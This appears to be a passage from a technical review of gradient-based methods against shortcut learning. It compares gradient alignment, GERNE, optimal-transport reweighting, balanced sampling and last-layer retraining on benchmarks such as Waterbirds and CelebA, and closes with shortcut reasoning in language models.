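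Li and colleagues argue that making the two gradient vectors equal, including their directions, can backfire. If the majority's gradient points toward using gender, the easiest way to reduce the difference may be to turn the minority's gradient the same way. Both groups' gradients would then produce a biased update. Matching only the sizes does not require the minority's gradient to change direction.

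Their evidence for this comes from Adult. Matching the vectors reduced the equalised odds gap from 0.140 to 0.106 at an *average precision* of 0.748, which here measures how well the network ranks high earners above low earners. Stronger matching reduced the gap to 0.061, but average precision fell to 0.732. Matching sizes with T = 2 reached a gap of 0.033 at an average precision of 0.751. Matching directions therefore helped, but it left a larger gap than matching sizes did, with lower average precision. *FAIRER* (Li, 2023) took nearly the opposite approach and aligned groups by the cosine similarity of their neurons' gradient-weighted contributions, so the case against matching directions is far from settled.

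The table gives the gap between groups, where lower is better, with average precision in brackets. The COMPAS dataset concerns reoffending, and its row uses the demographic parity gap. The "Fairness penalty" method adds the fairness measure itself to the loss.

| Dataset | Standard training | Oversampling | Fairness penalty | Group Contribution Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.096 (0.778) | 0.140 (0.762) | 0.051 (0.747) | 0.033 (0.751) |
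| Colored MNIST, two classes | 0.750 (0.995) | 0.020 (0.906) | 0.016 (0.907) | 0.013 (0.908) |
| COMPAS | 0.245 (0.649) | 0.029 (0.636) | 0.015 (0.634) | 0.0027 (0.633) |

On Colored MNIST, oversampling closed almost all of the gap, and Group Contribution Matching added less than a point. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10S, a ten-class set of photographs in which some classes are mostly grey and others mostly in colour. There, a different measure of bias fell from 0.074 to 0.066 with oversampling and to 0.028 with Group Contribution Matching, at almost the same accuracy.

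Matching gradients in only a small part of the network may be enough. On Adult, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the constants that the first layer adds to its outputs, and the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.058. Applying it to that layer's weights, which are far more numerous, reduced the gap only to 0.118 at the same precision. They used a different λ in each case and tested one small network, so the finding is worth following up but not yet established.

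### Extrapolating from two batches

GERNE, short for Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning, keeps the directions of the gradients and needs no second-order derivatives. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, draw two batches at every step, both with equal numbers from each class. The *biased batch* has the same mix of shortcut values within each class as the training data. The *less biased batch* is closer to an even mix. If a share s of a class has some shortcut value, and the shortcut has V possible values, that value's share of the class in the less biased batch is

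$$s_{lb} = s + c\left(\frac{1}{V}-s\right), \qquad 0 < c \le 1$$

With $g_b$ and $g_{lb}$ as the average gradients on the two batches, the network takes its step using

$$g_{\text{ext}} = g_{lb} + \beta\,(g_{lb} - g_b)$$

The difference $g_{lb}-g_b$ shows how the update changes when the shortcut becomes less reliable, and a positive β continues further in that direction.

Suppose there are two classes and two backgrounds, and 5% of each class conflicts with the shortcut. At c = 0.5, conflicting images make up 5% of the biased batch and 27.5% of the less biased one. Let $L_A$ and $L_K$ be the average losses on aligned and conflicting images. At β = 1, the extrapolated loss is

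$$2(0.725\,L_A + 0.275\,L_K) - (0.95\,L_A + 0.05\,L_K) = 0.5\,L_A + 0.5\,L_K$$

which is the loss on a perfectly balanced batch, although neither batch was balanced. In general, extrapolation simulates a batch in which the shortcut value has the share

$$s_{\text{ext}} = s + c(\beta+1)\left(\frac{1}{V}-s\right)$$

At β = −1, this is standard training with balanced classes. It is an even mix whenever c(β + 1) = 1. Beyond that point the conflicting images outweigh the aligned ones, as the same example shows:

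| β | Simulated share, aligned | Simulated share, conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| 3.22 | 0% | 100% |
| 3.5 | −6% | 106% |

A negative share means that training raises the loss on aligned images. Asaad and colleagues therefore keep β within the range where every share is between 0 and 1. With $s_{\max}$ as the largest share in the data, the range simplifies to

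$$-1 \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \frac{s_{\max}}{c\,(s_{\max}-1/V)} - 1$$

On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, with ten colours and c = 0.5, the upper limit on β is 1.22. Asaad and colleagues found that training was noisy at β = 1.2 and diverged above 1.22. The formula accounts for this apparent sensitivity, since raising β from 1 to 1.2 cuts the aligned images' simulated share from 10% to about 1%. A smaller c widens the usable range of β.

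### Reweighting with more noise

Because gradients add linearly, extrapolation has the same average effect as weighting each group's loss by its simulated share. In the example with 5% conflicting images, the supposed debiasing direction is

$$g_{lb} - g_b = 0.225\,(\nabla L_K - \nabla L_A)$$

on average, which is the difference between the two groups' gradients and nothing more. Any component on which the groups agree cancels in this difference, so β leaves it alone. The same is true of ordinary group weights that add up to one.

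GERNE still differs from reweighting in its noise. The supplement to *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* compares GERNE with a method that draws only the less biased batch and reweights the two groups to get the same expected loss. Suppose the network has already memorised the conflicting images, so that only the aligned ones contribute noise. At c = 0.5 and β = 1, the variance of the reweighted loss is then about a third of the variance of the aligned loss in a single batch. The variance under GERNE is at least 0.54 times that single-batch variance if the two batches share as many aligned images as possible, and about four times it if they are drawn separately. As β approaches its upper limit, the variance of the reweighted loss goes to zero, but GERNE's does not.

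Asaad and colleagues suggest that the extra noise helps the network escape sharp minima and generalise better. Their argument covers the variance of the loss, which doesn't establish a benefit to accuracy. The trade-off also seems odd, since GERNE processes two batches per step and gets a noisier estimate than one batch would give.

### Benchmark results

When the group labels are known, oversampling is the fairest baseline for GERNE because it is the special case with c = 1 and β = 0. The BFFHQ figures are accuracies on conflicting images only, while the others are unbiased accuracies.

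| Dataset | ρ | Oversampling | GERNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 72.1% | 85.2% |

Asaad and colleagues stress that GERNE wins every comparison, but its lead on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 is never more than 0.8 points and is often smaller than the variation between runs. The 13-point gain on BFFHQ is real, but the measure excludes aligned images, and going past balance is a direct way to trade accuracy on aligned images for accuracy on conflicting ones. Without the accuracy on aligned images, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from such a trade.

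An experiment on Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5% gives better evidence that the balance matters while the network learns. With c = 0.5, networks trained at β = 0 and β = 1 both reached about 100% accuracy on the conflicting training images. The network at β = 0, where the aligned images have a simulated share of about 55%, fitted the aligned training images better but did worse on unbiased test images.

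Asaad and colleagues also ran GERNE on the larger benchmarks, with different amounts of information about the groups. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Group labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Oversampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| Training and validation | Deep Feature Reweighting | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% |
| Training and validation | GERNE | 90.2% | 92.0% | 74.7% |
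| Validation only | Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.0% | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Validation only | GERNE | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| None | Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| None | GERNE | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |

The results with full labels are probably optimistic for every method, because the selection procedure picks settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set. A method with more settings to tune can gain more from this. In the supplement, when Asaad and colleagues trained on CelebA's validation images alone, GERNE reached 91.0% with settings chosen on the test set and 88.6% with settings chosen by cross-validation, although cross-validation also left a third fewer images to train on.

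Without any group labels, GERNE was no better than standard training on CivilComments and lost twelve points on CelebA. Asaad and colleagues attribute the CelebA drop to model selection. Most blond people in the validation set are women, so choosing settings by worst-class accuracy favours a model that relies on gender. Accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class.

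When the training data has no group labels, GERNE flags the samples in each class to which a standard network gives the lowest probabilities and treats them as the conflicting group. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, it reached roughly 70% accuracy by flagging only about 28 of the 249 conflicting images and no aligned ones. When it flagged 1% of the data instead, fewer than 40% of the flagged images were conflicting, and the best β rose again.

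A larger β can compensate for a contaminated group up to a point. If 40% of the flagged images conflict with the shortcut and almost none of the others do, a batch of only flagged images is still just 40% conflicting. Simulating an even split would require a weight of 1.25 on the flagged images and −0.25 on the rest. GERNE allows this because it lifts the upper limit on β when the groups are estimates, but training then pushes the loss up on the unflagged images, which are most of the data.

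### Tumours and tissue size

The same researchers applied GERNE to cancer images in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, November 2025). Microscope images of tissue can be thousands of pixels wide, so the researchers cut the images into patches and trained a network to predict whether each patch contained any tumour. Patches with tumour tend to be full of tissue, while those without it are mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue works as a shortcut. This shortcut fails on patches with a small piece of tumour, which often lie at the tumour's edge, where a surgeon has to decide how much to remove.

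Tissue area is continuous, so they split the patches into "small" and "large" at a threshold, once at 10% of the patch and once at 3%. *Balanced-class accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on patches with and without tumour.

| Method | Settings chosen by | Worst group, 10% | Balanced-class, 10% | Worst group, 3% | Balanced-class, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Balanced-class accuracy | 63.8% | 93.5% | 48.9% | 93.5% |
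| Standard training | Worst-group accuracy | 73.5% | 92.3% | 69.5% | 92.9% |
| GERNE | Worst-group accuracy | 80.9% | 90.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% |

GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about seven points at both thresholds. Selecting the standard network by worst-group accuracy had already raised it by 10 points at one threshold and 21 at the other, without changing the training method. At the 3% threshold, GERNE also lowered balanced-class accuracy by more than four points, which Asaad and colleagues describe as a minor decrease. They did not test oversampling, so it is unclear whether extrapolation achieved anything here that balanced batches would not.

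### Labels, computation and adaptation

Group Contribution Matching adapts to the network's current gradients, but it requires computing second-order derivatives, which Li and colleagues name as its main drawback. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) report minimal overhead for *FairGrad*, which also adapts during training by adjusting each group's weight according to whether the group is currently at an advantage.

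| Method | Groups during training | Computation per step | Does the balance adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Known or estimated | One ordinary gradient | Yes, in every batch |
| Group Contribution Matching | Known | Second-order derivatives | Yes, through the penalty |
| FairGrad | Known | Close to standard training | Yes, as groups gain or lose their advantage |
| GERNE | Known or estimated | Gradients on two batches | No, β stays fixed |

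Because β is fixed, GERNE has the same weakness as static reweighting, since the simulated shares don't change after the network has memorised the conflicting images. Asaad and colleagues used a fairly strong L2 penalty on the image datasets, which may have slowed the memorisation, and they list a β that changes during training as future work. Someone who has group labels and wants only the average effect of an even mix can get it from a single batch by weighting each group's average loss equally.

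## When do gradient statistics mislead or fail to help?

The corrections described so far treat a large gradient, or the low probability behind it, as a sign that a sample conflicts with the shortcut. But wrong labels and untidy handwriting also produce large gradients. Some datasets have too few conflicting samples to learn from, or several shortcuts at once. Simpler methods with the same tuning also match some of the published gains, which weakens the evidence for these corrections.

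### Wrong labels

Suppose 1% of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong at random and ρ is 99.5%. The 60,000 images then include 300 conflicting images and 600 mislabelled ones, and nearly all the mislabelled ones are aligned images, such as a red 0 labelled 4. A network that relies on colour gives the label 4 almost no probability on a red image, so the gradient contribution is close to 2, the same as for a green 0. A detector that found every image whose colour predicts the wrong label would flag about 900 images, two-thirds of them mislabelled.

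Training on a green 0 with the right label rewards the use of shape and penalises the use of colour, while training on a red 0 labelled 4 penalises both.

Wrong labels also distort the weights in gradient alignment. Suppose a network has learned shape and gives 99% probability to the digit in each image. With clean labels and γ = 1.6, the gradient contributions of the conflicting images would total 6 over the whole dataset, and the weight r on aligned images would be about 0.003. But the 600 mislabelled images each keep a contribution near 2, which raises the total for the flagged images to about 1,200 and r to 0.64. The aligned images then have over a hundred times the total weight of the correctly labelled conflicting ones, so colour is again an easy way to lower the loss. The balance returns only once the network has memorised the wrong labels.

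Zhao and colleagues added no label noise to their experiments, and Ahn and colleagues assume clean labels and leave noisy ones to future work. The nearest evidence comes from methods that use the same probability p in other ways. One is Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which retrains a network's last layer on held-out samples. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give its weights as

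$$\omega_i \propto \frac{e^{-k p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out samples in the same class and k sets how steeply the weight falls. Like 2 − 2p, this weight is largest when the network gives the true label no probability.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies. END picks samples by the network's uncertainty rather than its errors. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each sample with its nearest neighbours, then retrains the last layer. POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method.

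| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The group sizes in Waterbirds help explain the losses. At 10% label noise, about 350 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird", but only about 50 real waterbirds on land still have that label. So about seven in eight of the images labeled as the rarest group belong to the most common one.

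Just Train Twice can also make wrong labels the majority, which may explain why its accuracy fell far below chance. At 20% noise, about 700 landbirds on land have the wrong label and 2,800 have the right one, so repeating each error five times is enough to reverse the majority. Jo and colleagues took the figures for Just Train Twice and END from the paper that introduced END, and ran the other methods themselves.

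### Weighting by distance to trusted examples

POTER compares training samples with a *reference set* of validation samples whose labels and groups are known, instead of using the loss signal. For Waterbirds, the standard reference set consists of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A pretrained network that has not been trained on the bird task turns each image x into a list of features φ(x).

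The method then solves an *optimal transport* problem within each class. It spreads one unit of mass evenly over the class's n training images and looks for the cheapest way to move it onto the m reference images:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x'_j)\|_2^2, \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from training image i to reference image j. (In practice an extra term makes the problem faster to solve.) The solution also gives each training image a *dual potential* $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more mass. It is high for images that lie far from the reference set or in an overcrowded region. The weights are

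$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

with a constant τ that sets how sharply they differ. After giving the classes equal total weight and capping the largest weights, POTER trains one network in the ordinary way on samples drawn with these weights.

A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" has to match real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight, and so does a typical waterbird on water. With the original labels, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where uniform sampling gives every example a weight of 1.

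When Jo and colleagues weighted each image only by its distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Any number of training images can be close to the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport divides a fixed amount of reference mass among the training images.

POTER's lead over KNN-RAD was widest when all the wrong labels fell in the conflicting groups. On Waterbirds, as the noise in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's score fell from 88.1% to 7.5% and POTER's from 90.0% to 78.3%. But on CivilComments with 30% random noise, POTER scored 63.1%, about the same as AFR (63.3%) and KNN-RAD (62.9%). Jo and colleagues suggest that the main imbalance there is between toxic and non-toxic comments, which AFR also corrects.

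POTER's robustness depends on its reference data. The standard Waterbirds reference set has 599 conflicting images, two and a half times as many as the 240 in the training set. About 60 reference images were enough for 89.8% accuracy, and with nominally 30% of the reference labels wrong, accuracy was still 82.5%. A version without group labels used the whole validation set as its reference and reached 89.3%, but that set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in each class, so it was already free of the shortcut. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative validation set. They leave open what happens when a group is missing from it, which is hard to check without knowing the shortcut.

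### Hard samples when there is no shortcut

Even with clean labels, the detector tends to flag hard images when there is no shortcut to find, and gradient alignment then gives them extra weight. Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour and digit were independent, so there was no shortcut to correct. Standard training scored 97.8%, gradient alignment with estimated groups 96.8% and Learning from Failure 95.1%.

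The one-point loss is small next to the gain of about 16 points at ρ = 98%, but it means nearly 50% more mistakes. Most MNIST digits are easy to read, so the loss could be larger on a dataset with many ambiguous images.

### Few conflicting samples, or none

If every training image is aligned, gradient alignment cannot work. The conflicting total is zero, so r is zero and so is the loss. Estimated groups don't help either, because any images the detector flagged would be hard or mislabelled, and their colour and shape would still agree. For such data, Zhao and colleagues point to methods that directly discourage reliance on easy features, such as spectral decoupling. In their comparison, though, spectral decoupling did slightly worse than standard training in most settings.

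A handful of conflicting images makes a large difference. These are unbiased accuracies on Colored MNIST, with the true bias labels:

| ρ | Conflicting images | Standard training | Static reweighting | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 180 | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 99.95% | 30 | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

With 30 conflicting images, or about three per digit, a model trained with gradient alignment still classified more than half of the test images correctly. Part of the method's lead may come from skipping batches without conflicting images. At ρ = 99.9%, about 77% of batches of 256 contain none. Zhao and colleagues don't say at which epoch they measured these accuracies, which matters because static reweighting gets worse late in training.

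With 60 conflicting images to find, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand aligned images would produce as many false alarms as correct detections. Correct labels matter too, because if 1% of them were wrong, the mislabeled images would outnumber the conflicting ones by ten to one.

### Two shortcuts at once

A single division into aligned and conflicting samples cannot describe data with two shortcuts. On Multi-Color MNIST, where the left colour has ρ = 99% and the right colour 95%, Zhao and colleagues used their usual detector and compared gradient alignment with results from earlier work:

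| Left colour | Right colour | Learning from Failure | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 4.7% | 89.7% |
| conflicting | aligned | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.1% | 24.3% |
| Average | | 52.0% | 77.5% |

Learning from Failure seems to have replaced one shortcut with the other. A network trained the standard way relies mainly on the left-hand colour, but the Learning from Failure network was nearly always correct when the right-hand colour matched the digit and nearly always wrong when it didn't.

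The group sizes show how this can happen. Suppose the biased network uses only the left colour. It then misclassifies the roughly 600 images where that colour conflicts with the digit. The right colour still matches the digit in about 570 of these, or 95%, which is the same share as in the remaining images. The right colour therefore stays 95% reliable however the method weights the two groups. Both colours conflict with the digit in only about 30 training images.

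Gradient alignment avoided most of this trade-off and had the highest average of the five methods compared. But its accuracy was only 24.3% on images that conflict with both colours, so the problem is far from solved. PGD made large gains on Multi-bias MNIST, but that dataset had many more conflicting images for each shortcut.

### Tuning and the choice of epoch

Most of these methods use group labels at some point, even if only to choose their settings. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven methods on four datasets, and chose the best model by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points, including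 a drop of about 20 points for Just Train Twice. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

Standard training benefits from the same tuning. In one set of experiments, it reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 85.6% for Just Train Twice. Jo and colleagues report only 62.6% for standard training on the same dataset. A method that scores 86% would therefore beat their baseline by about 23 points but roughly match the tuned one.

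The choice of epoch can even reverse a ranking. On Zhao and colleagues' version of CelebA, Learning from Failure beats standard training by 7 points at the best epoch but trails it by 10 points at the last. Choosing the best of 100 epochs on test data also inflates the reported accuracy, because the best epoch may owe part of its score to chance. Gradient alignment is less affected than most methods, because its accuracy changes little late in training.

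### One name, several benchmarks

At ρ = 99.5%, standard training on Colored MNIST scores 45.4% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 60.9% in Ahn and colleagues'. The two teams used different kinds of network. Zhao's team also trained with the Adam optimiser and no augmentation, while Ahn's used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and added random crops, rotations and colour changes.

This makes it hard to say which gradient method is better. PGD reached 96.9%, compared with 80.4% for gradient alignment at its best epoch with true bias labels, but each improved on its own baseline by about 35 points. PGD also removed a larger share of its baseline's errors, 92% compared with 64% for gradient alignment. Only a test with the same network and data could settle which is better.

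Jo and colleagues' Colored MNIST is a different problem, with two classes and two colours. Colour matches the label in 80% of training images, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The correlation is reversed in the test set. Standard training classifies 12.9% of test images correctly, which would be below chance for two classes even without the wrong labels.

Authors also copy results from one paper to the next. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes baseline scores from the original papers wherever possible, for a fair comparison, but trains its own method on a vision transformer. Just Train Twice originally used ResNet-50 for images, so a difference between the two methods' scores may come from the network. Jo and colleagues also reuse published scores in their main comparison, where AFR scores 90.4% on Waterbirds. When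 they ran AFR themselves for the noise experiments, it scored 88.3%.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest remedy is to balance the data, either by drawing each group equally often or by discarding samples until every group is the size of the smallest. Idrissi and colleagues compared both approaches with more complex methods. They also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracies. All methods used group labels to choose their settings.

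| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group-balanced subset | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
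| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Class-balanced sampling did about as well as Just Train Twice without looking for conflicting samples, so it is the right baseline for PGD on the original CelebA and CivilComments. PGD's published 70.6% on CivilComments is three points higher than class-balanced sampling. Its 88.8% on CelebA is six points higher, but that figure doesn't fit with PGD's reported average accuracy.

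Class balance can't explain the gains from gradient alignment, because Zhao and colleagues used data with equal numbers in each class. On their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, the closest equivalent to group balancing is static reweighting with true bias labels. At the best epoch, gradient alignment with the same labels beat it by less than two points (87.9% against 86.0% on Waterbirds, and 92.3% against 90.7% on CelebA). At the last epoch, it led by about nine points on both datasets.

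A balanced subset might remove much of that late advantage, though Zhao and colleagues did not test subsets. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models without early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group-balanced sampling but by 1.5 for the subset. On Waterbirds, the subset contains 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it gave the best result in the table. Idrissi and colleagues take this to mean that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

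The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every form of balancing by more than eight points. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain the negation words that serve as the shortcut, so a network has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too crude for such a mild shortcut because it discards or underuses most of the data.

### Retraining only the last layer

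Deep Feature Reweighting goes further and leaves standard training as it is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the usual way, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set of held-out data with equal groups. On Waterbirds, that means 532 images at a time. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. These are worst-group accuracies:

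| Dataset | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

With clean training labels, POTER uses the same kind of validation data and does about as well, scoring 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. Jo and colleagues compare it only with a weaker variant that retrains the last layer on training data.

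Retraining the last layer works because the network had already learned to recognise birds. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a standard Waterbirds network scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised the score from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training data had no conflicting images. Gradient alignment could not help with such data, but a new last layer can use the bird features if balanced data are available from elsewhere.

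The Waterbirds networks started from features learned on a much larger image collection, which makes late repair easier. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and a harder object in the bottom half. When the shortcut was 95% or 99% reliable, a new last layer came close to the best accuracy possible. When it was 100% reliable, a new last layer still worked if the harder object was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Late repair can still fail if the intrinsic feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

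*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests last-layer retraining on medical data and finds that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to shortcuts.

The group balance of the held-out data seems to matter more than the retraining itself. Earlier work had found gains even when the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, and Hill and colleagues set out to explain why. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that standard training squeezes the features of each class together and that fresh data would escape this effect. Retraining brought large improvements when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. They argue that AFR and class-balanced retraining succeed because both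 methods balance the groups indirectly.

Nearly every method in this field needs group labels for tuning, so Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them to improve the model itself.

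## Do gradient signals help against shortcuts in language models?

Gradients can help against shortcuts in language models, but so far their direction has been more useful than their size. The CivilComments results came from a BERT classifier, which gives each comment a single label. A model that generates text is harder to correct because its loss covers many words, its training samples don't fall into obvious groups, and per-sample gradients take a lot of compute.

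### From one label to many tokens

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adds up a separate cross-entropy loss for every token in the target text:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token has its own gradient contribution, $2-2p_t$, which still takes very little computation, but the sum over a whole text is hard to interpret. Suppose a maths solution has 100 tokens of working and a one-token answer. If the model gives each token of working a probability of 0.95 and the answer 0.1, the working contributes 10.0 and the answer 1.8. A shortcut that makes the answer certain lowers the total only from 11.8 to 10.0, and unusual wording in the solution could hide a drop of that size.

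The groups are also unclear in written solutions. Waterbirds has four groups, from two kinds of bird on two backgrounds, but the shortcut in a written solution could be a keyword, a layout or a tone. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives an example from safety training, where a model can learn to refuse requests because of their format or vocabulary instead of their harmful intent. It attributes this to gradient starvation, based on a heuristic analysis of a simplified model.

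### What per-sample gradients cost

Ordinary training never stores a separate gradient for each sample. At each layer, as *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains, a sample's gradient is a sum over its tokens,

$$g_i = \sum_{\tau} \delta_{i\tau}\, a_{i\tau}^\top$$

where $a_{i\tau}$ is the layer's input at token τ and $\delta_{i\tau}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Training software sums over all samples at once and keeps only the total. For a model with 9 billion parameters, one gradient takes 18 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so storing them separately for a batch of 32 would take 576 gigabytes. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, add that gradient-based selection generally needs extra passes through the model, and that long texts inflate the intermediate arrays.

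Gradient norms are much cheaper. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) describes techniques from privacy research, where training limits the length of each sample's gradient. They work through one layer at a time and, for common layer types, can get the norm without forming the gradient, because

$$\|g_i\|_2^2 = \sum_{\tau,\tau'} (\delta_{i\tau}\cdot\delta_{i\tau'})\,(a_{i\tau}\cdot a_{i\tau'})$$

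The number of terms grows with the square of the text's length. A related calculation in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) raised the time per training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds on GPT-2, a small model by current standards.

### Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), which uses two gradient signals. One is the directional agreement between a sample's gradient $g_s$ and the *validation gradient* $g_V$, the average gradient on held-out problems that the shortcut does not solve:

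$$A(s) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_V\|}$$

The other is the share of gradient norm that falls on the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens:

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \|\nabla_\theta \ell_t\|}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer or reasoning}} \|\nabla_\theta \ell_t\|}$$

Low agreement and a high answer share both raise the sample's score S, which lowers its weight w:

$$S(s) = \alpha\max(0,\,\tau_A - A(s)) + \beta\max(0,\,R(s)-\tau_R), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\lambda S(s)}$$

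Cao and colleagues set α = β = 1, $\tau_A$ = 0.3, $\tau_R$ = 0.5 and λ = 3. A sample with A = 0.1 and R = 0.8 then has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and a weight of $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. A sample with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 keeps its full weight.

The answer share R depends heavily on the length of the solution. With 200 tokens of working and a one-token answer, R exceeds 0.5 only if the answer token's gradient norm is larger than the other 200 tokens' norms combined. A threshold of 0.5 may therefore suit short synthetic problems better than long solutions.

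Cao and colleagues also say that shortcut samples produce strong gradients. As with images, this can be true early in training but not once the network has fitted the samples. An answer token with a probability of 0.99, for example, has a gradient contribution of only 0.02. SART's score doesn't depend on the claim, because A and R are both ratios in which the length of the gradient cancels. The method can still flag a sample that the network has already fitted, but reducing that sample's weight changes very little.

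### Does the projection remove the right part?

SART also edits the gradients of samples whose agreement is below 0.3. It subtracts the component that lies along the validation gradient:

$$g_s' = g_s - \gamma\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_V}{\|g_V\|^2}\,g_V$$

with γ = 1. Cao and colleagues describe this as removing a direction that does not transfer to genuine reasoning. But a small gradient descent step along $g_s$ changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_V$. Suppose $g_V$ = (1, 0) and $g_s$ = (0.1, 0.995), so the agreement is 0.1. The step would lower the validation loss by 0.1η. After the projection the gradient is (0, 0.995), and the step no longer lowers it at all.

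The projection helps when the agreement is negative, because it removes the part of the update that would raise the validation loss. When the agreement is between 0 and 0.3, the projection removes the useful part. Cao and colleagues report that the agreement of samples without the shortcut clusters symmetrically around zero, so about half of these samples would lose the useful part of their update.

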